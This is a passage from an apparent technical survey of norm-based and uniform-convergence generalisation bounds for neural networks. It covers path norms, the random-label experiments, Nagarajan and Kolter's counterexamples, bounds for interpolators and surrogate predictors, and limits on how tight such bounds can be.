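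Huang and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to bound the error from having a finite sample. This error scales as $K/\sqrt m$, while the approximation error falls as $K$ grows, so they choose $K$ to balance the two. For Lipschitz functions of 100 inputs, their bound on the excess squared error shrinks only as $m^{-1/853}$, compared with the best possible rate of $m^{-1/51}$ without a norm limit.

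The rates are much better if the target function has a suitable structure. Suppose it combines 128 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, using a Lipschitz function at each step. The approximation exponent is then $-1/42$, compared with $-1/1{,}089$ for a general Lipschitz function of 128 inputs. Huang and colleagues do not know whether any of these rates is optimal.

Greater depth can also reduce the norm that a function requires. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024), Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues study functions of $2D$ inputs that three-layer relu networks can approximate with a sum of squared weights polynomial in $D$. Two-layer networks need a sum of at least $2^{cD\ln D}$ for some constant $c>0$, even with unlimited width. The proof turns any two-layer network with small norms into a narrow one by sampling hidden units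 at random. Earlier work had shown that narrow two-layer networks cannot approximate these functions.

The difference also affects learning. A two-layer learner that penalises the norm can fit a moderate number of examples with a much smaller norm than the target function requires, so it learns a different function. Parkinson and colleagues prove that it needs a number of examples exponential in $D$, while a three-layer learner needs only polynomially many. If a two-layer learner of this kind needs only polynomially many examples for some family of functions, so does a three-layer one.

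## The values the bounds take on trained networks

For standard image classifiers, a bound that covers every setting of the weights is useless, because these networks can fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained several networks with the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy, and a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units reached 99.3%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels.

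A single draw of the random signs gives a good estimate of a class's Rademacher complexity. If a two-class network fits one random labelling of 50,000 images perfectly, McDiarmid's inequality lets us conclude with 99% confidence that the complexity of its class is at least 0.986. The bound on the generalization gap is then vacuous, even for the true labels, because the complexity depends on the images and the class, not on the labels.

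A bound for a smaller class could still work, because networks trained on true labels may have smaller norms than networks trained on random ones, or larger margins for the same norms. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and divided its margins by their norm-based complexity $C$. The resulting values were much smaller with random labels than with true ones.

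It's not obvious why the norms should be small. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues removed weight decay and random cropping, the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels fell only from 89% to 86%. If small norms explain this accuracy, they must come mostly from the training algorithm.

### Ranking thousands of networks

A norm may be far too large to give a useful bound and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying seven choices such as depth, width, learning rate and optimiser, and stopped each at the same low training loss. For each network they computed more than 40 measures, some taken from proved bounds and others from earlier experiments.

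Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by checking, for pairs of networks, whether the network with the larger value also had the larger generalisation gap. The score, Kendall's rank correlation, is the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, a measure built from spectral norms scored about $-0.54$, so it ordered only 23% of pairs correctly. The path norm with squared weights scored about 0.37, or 69% of pairs. Some measures of how much the weights can change before the training loss rises scored higher. Because a single hyperparameter, such as depth, can dominate the overall score, they also scored pairs that differed in only one hyperparameter.

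*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that an average can hide systematic failures. It grouped the comparisons by what had changed between the two networks and judged each measure by its worst group. No measure predicted the direction of the change in generalization error reliably in every group.

The norm-based bounds do worse as numerical guarantees. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) describe them in *Bound to Disagree* as computable but generally vacuous. Gonon and colleagues found an extreme case when they measured the path norms of ImageNet classifiers. The path norm of the 18-layer ResNet-18 was about $10^{30}$, and those of deeper ResNets were too large to store as single-precision numbers. Dividing $10^{30}$ by the square root of the number of training images still leaves about $10^{27}$.

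### How much the optimiser changes the path norm

Rankings mostly test the direction of a change, but Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also looked at its size. They trained the same network on the same data, changing one setting at a time, and compared the change in each norm with the change in test error.

The main example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST. The experiments vary the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the optimiser, which is either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around $0.1$ and did not consistently rise or fall as the training set grew. With Adam at a learning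 rate of 0.001, it was between $10^5$ and $10^6$ on small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between these three combinations of optimiser and learning rate. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove its large changes.

These values come from the squared-weight version of the path norm, divided by $\sqrt m$. This version is never larger than the path norm in the bounds, which sums absolute path weights.

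Zhang and Louis also trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST digits, both intact and with the pixels scrambled by independent random permutations, which destroy the information in the images. The last column of the table gives a bound that does not use the trained weights.

| Optimiser | Images | Test error | Path norm | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | intact | 2.5% | 2,973 | 0.10 |
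| Adam | intact | 1.4% | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| SGD | scrambled | 46.0% | 67 | 0.50 |
| Adam | scrambled | 43.7% | 0.084 | 0.50 |

On intact images, the path norm differs between the two optimisers by a factor of about 135,000. Multiplying the SGD value by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ shows that the sum of absolute path weights is at least 297,000, which is far too large for a useful bound. Scrambling the pixels makes the task close to impossible, yet the path norm under SGD falls by a factor of 44. Under Adam, it rises by a factor of about four.

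Random labels produced a similar reversal. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between $10^4$ and $10^5$ and fell as the share of wrong labels increased. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose as that share increased.

The norms also keep changing after the network has fitted its training data. On FashionMNIST with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and kept rising after training accuracy reached 100%. With SGD, it was near 500 and slowly declined.

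These differences probably arise because the optimisers find different solutions among the many that fit the data. In linear regression, Zhang and Louis had shown that the same norm can grow with the sample size or level off, depending on which solution the learner is biased toward. They suggest that something similar happens in ResNet-50, but have not proved it.

These examples show some of the largest differences, and typical ones are smaller. In a broader comparison, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they computed the median ratio of path norms between pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The median over the six combinations was about 2.9. The ratio was about 1.3 for a small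 convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and between 4 and 5 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST.

The typical ratio for the product of the spectral norms was about $10^{28}$. Depth accounts for much of this. Tripling the norm of each of 50 layers multiplies the product by about $7\times10^{23}$.

### Larger weights, same function

Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the previous layer to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the normalised outputs. A network is scale-invariant if multiplying all its trained weights $\theta$ by any $c>0$ leaves the function it computes unchanged.

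For such a network, the gradient of the loss at $c\theta$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at $\theta$. A training step therefore needs a learning rate $c^2$ times as large to make the same relative change to weights $c$ times as large. Zhang and Louis, extending earlier work by Li and Arora, use this to construct two training runs that compute the same function at every step. The first has a constant learning rate and constant weight decay. The second has an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay, and after $t$ steps its weights are $\alpha^{-t}$ times those of the first, for a constant $\alpha<1$.

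With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows $\alpha=0.9995$. After 10,000 steps, the weights in the second run are about 150 times as large as in the first. If we added normalisation after both hidden layers of the running network and kept its output layer fixed, the second run would end with a path norm about 22,000 times as large as the first run's and make the same predictions.

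Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected, scale-invariant network on MNIST. As they made the learning rate grow faster, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%.

Batch normalisation allows a simple remedy. After training, the layer divides by fixed numbers, which we can absorb into the weights before computing any norm. Multiplying the original weights by 150 also multiplies these numbers by 150, so the absorbed weights don't change. The argument is therefore a good reason not to use the norms of the raw weights in a batch-normalised network, but it doesn't affect a norm-based bound computed from the absorbed weights. The remedy fails for layer normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the input.

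### Is sensitivity to training a fault?

One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers can learn different functions. Zhang and Louis accept this when the function changes, and object only to large changes in the measure without matching changes in the test error or the predictions. Their MNIST example is less clear-cut than the path norms suggest, because the Adam network has a smaller path norm than the SGD network and also makes 44% fewer test errors. The path norm therefore ranks the two networks correctly, but the difference in path norm is far out of proportion to the difference in test error.

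An upper bound is a valid guarantee even if it is enormous for a network that does well, so the experiments don't contradict the theorems about path norms. But they make it hard to argue that a small path norm explains why these networks do well.

Others reply that better-normalised measures avoid the problem. Zhang and Louis's scores partly support this. A PAC-Bayes measure that scales its noise to the size of each weight typically differed by only about 9% between networks with similar test errors. But stability does not make a measure a good guide to test error, since the number of weights does not vary between training runs and is still a poor guide. A simpler PAC-Bayes measure, which grows with the norm of the weights, varied less than the path norm but had nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST.

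Zhang and Louis prefer the marginal-likelihood bound in the table. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, and is small when this probability is relatively large. The bound rises from 0.10 to 0.50 when scrambling destroys the information in the images. However, they estimate the probability from an infinitely wide version of the network, and the bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data. By construction, the bound is the same for SGD and Adam, so it cannot explain any difference between them.

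### Small convolutional networks

A few papers report norm-based bounds below 1 on real data. Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, claims the first such bounds from Rademacher complexity for deep networks. They are for convolutional networks on MNIST, and only for a small number of classes.

The main theorem bounds the complexity by

$$c\sqrt{\frac{D+1}{m}}\times\text{a product of layer norms},$$

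where $c$ is 1 or 2 depending on the first activation function, and the inputs are standardised so that each coordinate has a mean square of 1. A fully connected layer contributes its row ℓ1 norm. A convolutional layer contributes the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its filters. A filter has few weights, so this sum can be small even if the layer has many outputs.

The bound grows with the number of classes because the margin compares the correct class with all the others. With $K$ classes, Truong multiplies the complexity by $2K$, whereas earlier work by Koltchinskii and Panchenko multiplied it by $K(2K-1)$. For ten classes, the factor is 20 instead of 190. With 784 pixels, 60,000 images, $c=1$, a norm product of 1 and a margin threshold of 1, the complexity term in the margin bound is 0.92 for two classes and 4.6 for ten. The bound is therefore below 1 only when there are few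 classes and the norm product is small compared with the margin.

Truong also concludes that the complexity of relu networks depends on depth only through the norm product. He writes $\mathrm{relu}(t)$ as $(t+|t|)/2$ and enlarges the class at each layer to include the absolute values of its functions. This is supposed to remove relu without the factor of 2 that ordinary peeling introduces.

That step is wrong. For the output vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, one relu layer with row ℓ1 norm 1 raises the expected largest absolute sum from 1.5 to 1.625. Adding absolute values to the class doesn't prevent this increase, because neither vector has a negative entry. The step works for odd functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, for which Neyshabur and colleagues had already avoided the factor of 2. For relu networks, ordinary peeling would restore that factor at every hidden layer, and with three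 hidden layers a bound of 0.92 would become more than 7. The theorem may still be true for relu, but it needs a different proof.

### Shallow networks and distance from initialisation

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain bounds below 1 for much larger networks, but with only one hidden layer. They measure how far training moves each hidden unit from its initial weights, and weight this distance by the unit's effect on the output. If unit $k$ has incoming weights $w_k$, initial incoming weights $w_k^0$ and outgoing weight $v_k$, their path norm is

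$$\kappa=\sum_{k=1}^h|v_k|\,\|w_k-w_k^0\|.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\kappa$ is at most $\|v\|\,\|W-W_0\|_F$, the product that appears in earlier bounds. If all outgoing weights are equal and only one of the $h$ units moves, for example, $\kappa$ is smaller than this product by a factor of $\sqrt h$.

For inputs of length 1 and a 1-Lipschitz activation function $\phi$, their complexity bound is at most

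$$\frac{\|v\|}{m}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{k=1}^h\phi(w_k^0\cdot x_i)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa\,(2+\sqrt5+c_h)}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\|v\|$ and $\kappa$ stand for the largest values allowed in the class, and $c_h$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{\ln h}$.

The first term accounts for training only the output weights. With the hidden layer fixed at its initial weights, the network is a linear predictor on the hidden units' outputs. A lower bound in the same paper shows that, for relu networks, this term can be reduced by at most a constant factor.

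The second term covers the change in the hidden layer. The proof divides the change in each unit's output by the distance its weights have moved. It then groups the possible changes by unit and distance, with each group covering distances up to twice those of the previous one, which gives a finite number of function classes. Choosing the best of $N$ classes adds a term of order $\sqrt{\ln N}$, for much the same reason as in Massart's lemma, and $c_h$ comes from this term. Units whose weights have hardly moved need a separate argument, because the proof would otherwise divide by very small distances.

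Magen and Shamir left the ReLU case open. In 2024, Daniely and Granot proved a bound for general Lipschitz activation functions, but its constants are hard to work out. The new bound also covers ReLU, and all its constants are explicit.

Lei and Xie evaluated the bound on two binary classification tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units on MNIST, and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The largest had about 268 million weights, more than 20,000 per training example. The bound on the gap stayed below 1 in every case and changed little with width. They also computed eight earlier kinds of bound, including all constants except a smoothness factor in Magen and Shamir's, and none of the eight stayed below 1 in every case.

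The result depends on the weights moving very little during training. For the widest MNIST network, each unit of $\kappa$ adds up to 0.28 to the bound on the gap, so this part alone can exceed 1 once $\kappa$ is above about 2.6. Lei and Xie used a small learning rate and stopped when the training error fell below 10%, or after 20 passes through MNIST or 50 through CIFAR-10. The weights would probably move further in networks trained until they fit every example.

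A bound below 1 is a weak requirement for these tasks. Guessing between two equally common classes gives an error rate of 0.5, so the training loss plus the bound on the gap would have to be below 0.5 to show that a network has learned anything. Telling a 1 from a 7 is also one of the easier image classification problems.

The bound can also depend on width. Lei and Xie state that the first term does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard way to draw the initial weights. This holds if the variance of each weight is $2/h$. With the more common choice of $2/D$, the sum over hidden units is about $h/D$ for each input, and the first term grows like $\sqrt h$. With 1,024 inputs, the first term is 16 times as large at 262,144 hidden units as at 1,024.

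The theorem covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't apply to the network in the running example, which has two. Lei and Xie leave deeper and convolutional networks as open problems.

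## Whether any bound over a whole class can explain generalisation

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that narrowing the class to the networks that training produces does not always fix a vacuous bound. They give examples in which every function the algorithm is likely to learn has a low test error, yet uniform convergence over just those functions gives a nearly vacuous bound.

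### Bounds that rise with the sample size

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument starts from an experiment on MNIST. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 by stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Larger training sets gave a lower test error but also larger weights.

| Quantity | Growth with $m$ | Effect of ten times as much data |
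|---|---|---|
| Test error | $m^{-0.43}$ | multiplied by 0.37 |
| Distance from initialisation | $m^{0.4}$ | multiplied by 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | $m$ | multiplied by 10 |
| Spectrally normalised bounds | $m^{0.68}$ | multiplied by 4.8 |

The last row covers the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, both in versions that measure weights from their initial values. Both bounds divide by $\sqrt m$, but the product of spectral norms grows faster than $\sqrt m$. A bound based on the number of weights is also vacuous for these networks, but it falls like $1/\sqrt m$.

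A larger margin threshold doesn't remove the problem. With the median training margin as the threshold, the bounds still grow like $m^{0.48}$, and the margin loss on the training set alone is about one half.

Centring the ball somewhere other than the initial weights doesn't help either. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on separate samples of size $m$, and the distance between the trained weights also grew with $m$. Any ball that contains the likely results of training must then grow too.

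The increase depends on how the networks are trained. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell like $m^{-0.23}$ and the test error like $m^{-0.44}$. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant. So the experiment shows only that these bounds can move in the wrong direction.

### A classifier that memorises noise

Nagarajan and Kolter use a linear example, simple enough to work out by hand, to examine whether a better choice of norm could fix this. Each input has a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than $m$. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise part $\xi$ does not depend on the label. It is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32.

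The learner is a linear classifier with weights $w_1$ for the signal and $w_2$ for the noise, both starting at zero. It takes one gradient step, which adds $y_ix_i$ to the weights for each training example:

$$w_1=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i(2y_iu)=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\xi_i.$$

On a new example, the signal contributes $2mu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin. The noise contributes $y\,w_2\cdot\xi$, which has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, this standard deviation is about 1, and the error rate is about 0.004%.

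Because $w_2$ includes each training example's own noise, that noise adds $\|\xi_i\|^2\approx32$ to the example's margin, bringing it to about 36. If we reverse the noise in every training example (replacing $\xi_i$ by $-\xi_i$) and keep the signal and the label, this contribution becomes $-32$ and the margin falls to about $-28$. The classifier then misclassifies every reversed example, although it is almost perfect on new data.

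Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. This makes it hard for a uniform bound to exclude. To define the tightest possible bound, choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $H$ contain only the classifiers $h_S$ learned from samples $S$ in $\mathcal S$. The bound is the smallest value of

$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S}\;\sup_{h\in H}\;|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)|$$

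over all choices of $\mathcal S$. Here $\hat R_S$ is the average error on the sample $S$.

The random samples $S$ and $S'$ each lie outside $\mathcal S$ with probability at most $\delta$. If $\delta\le\frac14$, there must therefore be a case where both are in $\mathcal S$ and the learned classifier behaves as described. Its expected error is at most some small $\varepsilon$, but its error on $S'$ is 1, so the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. We could avoid this by discarding a different set of unlucky samples for each classifier, but a uniform bound allows only one set for all of them.

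The theorem holds for every $\varepsilon>0$ once $D$ exceeds a constant times the larger of $m\ln(m/\delta)$ and $m\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. It also holds for the margin loss in place of the 0-1 loss. For comparison, the learned weights have norm about $6\sqrt m$, so with a margin threshold of 36, the usual bound for linear predictors has a complexity term of about 1.9 at every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds whose value depends on the learned weights, such as $\|w\|/\sqrt m$, which people often call data-dependent. For most samples, the bound for the learned classifier must still be at least $1-\varepsilon$, because it must also hold for that classifier on the reversed sample.

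### The same effect in a relu network

The linear example has noise coordinates by design. For a more natural case, Nagarajan and Kolter drew points uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units to tell the spheres apart. As the number $m$ of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt m$.

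They then moved each training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 points. Plots of the decision boundary suggest that it bends around both spheres near a training point, which would explain why the network gives the moved point its old label. Near a new point, the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

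They conjecture from this that trained deep networks have decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training data. These irregularities hardly affect the test error but prevent uniform convergence.

With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the argument does not apply in that setting. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

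The paper's theorem concerns particular constructed problems, though some readers see it as close to fatal for norm-based bounds in general. Leroux and colleagues describe it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise random noise. But the theorem does not rely on such networks, since every classifier in its restricted class has a low test error. The random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, not this theorem, rule out bounds over all the functions a network can compute.

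### One-sided bounds

The large gap in these examples is in the harmless direction, since the classifier does well on new data and badly on one particular sample. In the restricted class, $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ because no classifier has an expected error above $\varepsilon$. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds.

That observation cannot prove generalisation, because it assumes the low test error we want to explain. The usual tools do not provide another proof, because they bound both directions at once. Symmetrisation, for example, gives the same bound, twice the Rademacher complexity, for both $\hat R_S(h)-R(h)$ and $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$.

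In the linear example, the complexity of the losses must therefore be about one half, the largest possible value for 0-1 losses. By Massart's lemma, the class must produce at least about $e^{m/2}$ different loss vectors on some samples, even though all its members have nearly the same low test error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the main ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for a single network have the same limitation.

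*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves that one-sided uniform convergence can fail too, using a regression problem that Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro had studied. The problem has a few useful features and very many useless ones, whose total variance $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $m$. The smallest-norm linear predictor that fits every training label exactly has an expected error that approaches the best possible, and its squared norm grows like $m/\lambda$. But some predictors whose norms are no larger than that predictor's have an expected squared error that exceeds their training error by an amount of order $\sqrt{m/\lambda}$, which tends to infinity.

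### Only predictors that fit the data

The predictors that cause this failure don't fit the training data perfectly. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore restrict the class to interpolators, which have zero training error. This also removes the difficulty with reversed noise, because a classifier that gets every example in $S'$ wrong is not an interpolator of $S'$.

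They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and squared loss. Let $\tau$ be the mean squared length of an input. With high probability, every interpolator with norm at most $M$ has an expected error of at most about

$$\frac{M^2\tau}{m},$$

provided $M$ is at least the norm of the true weights $w^*$. This is the square of $M\sqrt{\tau/m}$, the usual bound on the complexity of linear predictors.

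The constant in front matters more than usual here because, if the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, no predictor can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$, and a bound of $2\sigma^2$ could never show that a predictor is close to optimal. Earlier results for general data had a large constant and logarithmic factors. Koehler and colleagues prove that for Gaussian inputs the constant tends to 1.

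They also bound the smallest norm an interpolator needs. If the inputs' variance is spread over many more than $m$ directions, this norm is at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{m/\tau}$, where the second term is the cost of fitting the noise. Substituting it for $M$ gives

$$\left(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac\tau m}\right)^2,$$

which approaches $\sigma^2$ when $\tau$ grows more slowly than $m$ and $\|w^*\|$ stays bounded. For example, take $\sigma=\|w^*\|=1$ and $\tau=100$. As $m$ rises from 10,000 to a million, the norm grows from 11 to 101, but the bound falls from 1.21 to 1.02. A norm that grows with the sample size is therefore not always a sign that a norm-based bound will fail.

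This is the clearest case in which a norm-based bound over a class explains why a predictor that fits noise still does well. The bound also covers interpolators whose norms are slightly larger than necessary, which an analysis of the minimum-norm solution alone does not. The paper's main theorem extends to classes other than norm balls by replacing $M\sqrt\tau$ with the Gaussian width of the class, which is related to Rademacher complexity. However, the proof depends heavily on Gaussian inputs, and the predictors are linear. The paper leaves extending the result to other data as an open problem.

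### A simpler predictor nearby

Another response keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned predictor $h$ with a surrogate $Q$ that depends less on the details of the sample. The expected gap splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[R(h)-\hat R(h)]=\mathbb E[R(h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(h)].$$

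Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. The other two parts compare $h$ with $Q$, one on new data and the other on the training data.

They test the idea on a problem modelled on the reversed-noise example. The inputs are random strings of $b$ bits, and the label depends on whether at least half of the bits are 1. The opposite of an input is the string with every bit flipped. The learner is wrong on the opposites of its training inputs, unless they are also in the training set, and right on every other string. With $m$ training inputs, its error rate is at most $m/2^b$, but its error on the sample of opposites is usually 1, so uniform convergence fails.

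The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training input. For each prediction, it redraws those bits at random and then applies the original learner. On average, this leaves the error rate on new data unchanged. But each training input now causes an error at its opposite only if the redrawn bits match the original ones, which has probability $2^{-k}$.

Massart's lemma then handles the surrogates. There are at most $2^{(b-k)m}$ of them, one for each possible set of remembered bits, and the loss of a surrogate on any example is at most $m2^{-k}$. The number of surrogates is huge, but their loss vectors are short. The resulting bound on the expected gap is

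$$\frac{m-1}{2^b}+2\sqrt{\ln2}\;2^{-k}\sqrt{m\bigl((b-k)m+1\bigr)}.$$

For 60,000 examples of 100 bits, forgetting 20 bits gives a bound of 0.85, and forgetting 30 gives 0.0008.

For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use a surrogate that is the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. The class of possible surrogates satisfies uniform convergence under suitable conditions on the inputs. The difference in training error between the surrogate and the original interpolator approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which is the best achievable expected error.

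It is debatable whether the surrogate approach still explains generalisation by uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter considered setting the noise weights $w_2$ to zero in their linear example. The resulting classifier has few weights and a good bound, but they objected that this wouldn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises. The surrogate approach allows for this by using separate arguments to account for the differences between the surrogate and the original. Much of the explanation lies in those arguments, which require knowing which information to discard. Koehler and colleagues add that the surrogate argument for regression does not identify a low norm as the reason for good generalisation, or predict how other low-norm interpolators will do.

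### Limits on how tight a bound can be

A bound can always hold and still be far too large in the cases of interest. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every data distribution. The paper proves that when the class is large compared with the training sample, no bound computed only from the sample, the learned function and the class is uniformly tight.

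Suppose a class can produce every labelling of $d$ points, new examples are drawn uniformly from those points, and the sample contains $m\le d/2$ of them. Now consider a function $h$ that fits the sample. Perhaps the true labels come from $h$ itself, and its error is 0. Or perhaps the labels on the unseen points have nothing to do with $h$, in which case it is wrong on about half of them, and its error is about $(d-m)/(2d)$. The sample and the function are the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least

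$$\frac{d-m}{4d}\ge\frac18$$

in one of them. The full theorem shows that such failures affect a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution, not just one contrived pair. It applies to the network in the running example only if that network's VC dimension is at least 120,000, about six times its number of weights.

Knowing the algorithm helps to predict its error, but is not always enough. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some functions well from a small sample, there can be other functions whose samples it cannot distinguish from theirs. It fails on those other functions, and the failure cannot be detected from the sample. In one example with 11 labels, the true error of the learned function is always either 0 or $10/11$. No method, even one given a full description of the algorithm, can predict this error to within 0.45 with probability above 0.6, when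 a coin toss between the two values succeeds half the time.

These theorems allow any relation between inputs and labels, including a random one. Real data are more regular, so a bound may still be tight for the problems people care about. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that one could reject uniform tightness as a goal. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state the distributions or algorithms for which it should be tight. Held-out data avoid the limit because the theorem covers only estimates computed from the training sample, but a test score doesn't explain why the network does well.

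### Classes that depend on the data or the optimiser

One way to use more information is to let the class itself depend on the sample. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds over the set of weights that an algorithm visits in a single training run. One result, due to Dupuis and colleagues, combines Rademacher complexity with PAC-Bayes theory. Let $P$ be a distribution over sets of weights, fixed in advance, and let $Q_S$ be the distribution of the visited set $V$ given the sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

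$$\mathbb E_{V\sim Q_S}\Bigl[\sup_{w\in V}\bigl(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\bigr)\Bigr]\le2\,\mathbb E_{V\sim Q_S}\bigl[\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(V)\bigr]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{9\lambda}{8m}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(V)$ is the complexity of the losses on the visited set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $V$ contains only the final network, the complexity is 0, and the divergence has to account for everything the network has learned from the sample. With 60,000 examples and the best $\lambda$, the last two terms stay below 1 only if the divergence is below about 13,300, which is slightly less than one bit per weight for the network in the running example.

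The divergence is also very hard to compute for practical optimisers. Recent work in the survey replaces it with a stability assumption, which limits how much the visited set can change when some training examples change. This makes the bound easier to state, but using it requires showing that the optimiser is stable enough.

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, use random signs to study the optimiser directly. They hold the weights fixed and consider the set $U$ of updates that the optimiser could make in its next step. If $\xi_i$ is the difference between the gradient on example $i$ and the average gradient, their complexity for a batch of $n$ examples is

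$$\mathbb E\sup_{u\in U}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\xi_i\cdot u\right|.$$

It measures how strongly random variation in the gradients can match a possible update. A guaranteed decrease in loss for one step of stochastic gradient descent or Adam follows from this measure.

This guarantee applies to expected error only if each batch consists of fresh examples. Training usually draws its batches from a fixed dataset, in which case the loss in the theorem is the average loss on that dataset. So although the definition resembles ordinary Rademacher complexity, the result is mainly about optimisation and does not bound the generalisation gap of a network trained on the same data many times.

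Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow one network's outputs during training instead of bounding a whole class. They prove that training errors left in certain directions of the output space cannot affect predictions on any test input. In the other directions, under a stability assumption, the effect of noise grows more slowly than the effect of consistent patterns in the data. This resembles the linear example, where memorised noise barely affects new predictions, but the argument doesn't have to cover the learned classifier on a reversed sample.

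### Does a small norm make a function easy to learn?

Shifting a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, so the bound for linear predictors depends on the radius of the set of allowed weights rather than on their distance from zero. Norm-based bounds are often taken to mean that functions with small norms are easy to learn and functions with large norms are hard, but Ebtekar and colleagues write that "this intuition is incorrect".

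Suppose a class contains all weight vectors within distance 1 of a fixed vector of length 1,000. On 60,000 inputs of length at most 1, a bound based on the largest norm bounds the complexity by 4.1. Subtracting the fixed vector from every weight vector first reduces the bound to 0.0041, the same as for weights within distance 1 of zero.

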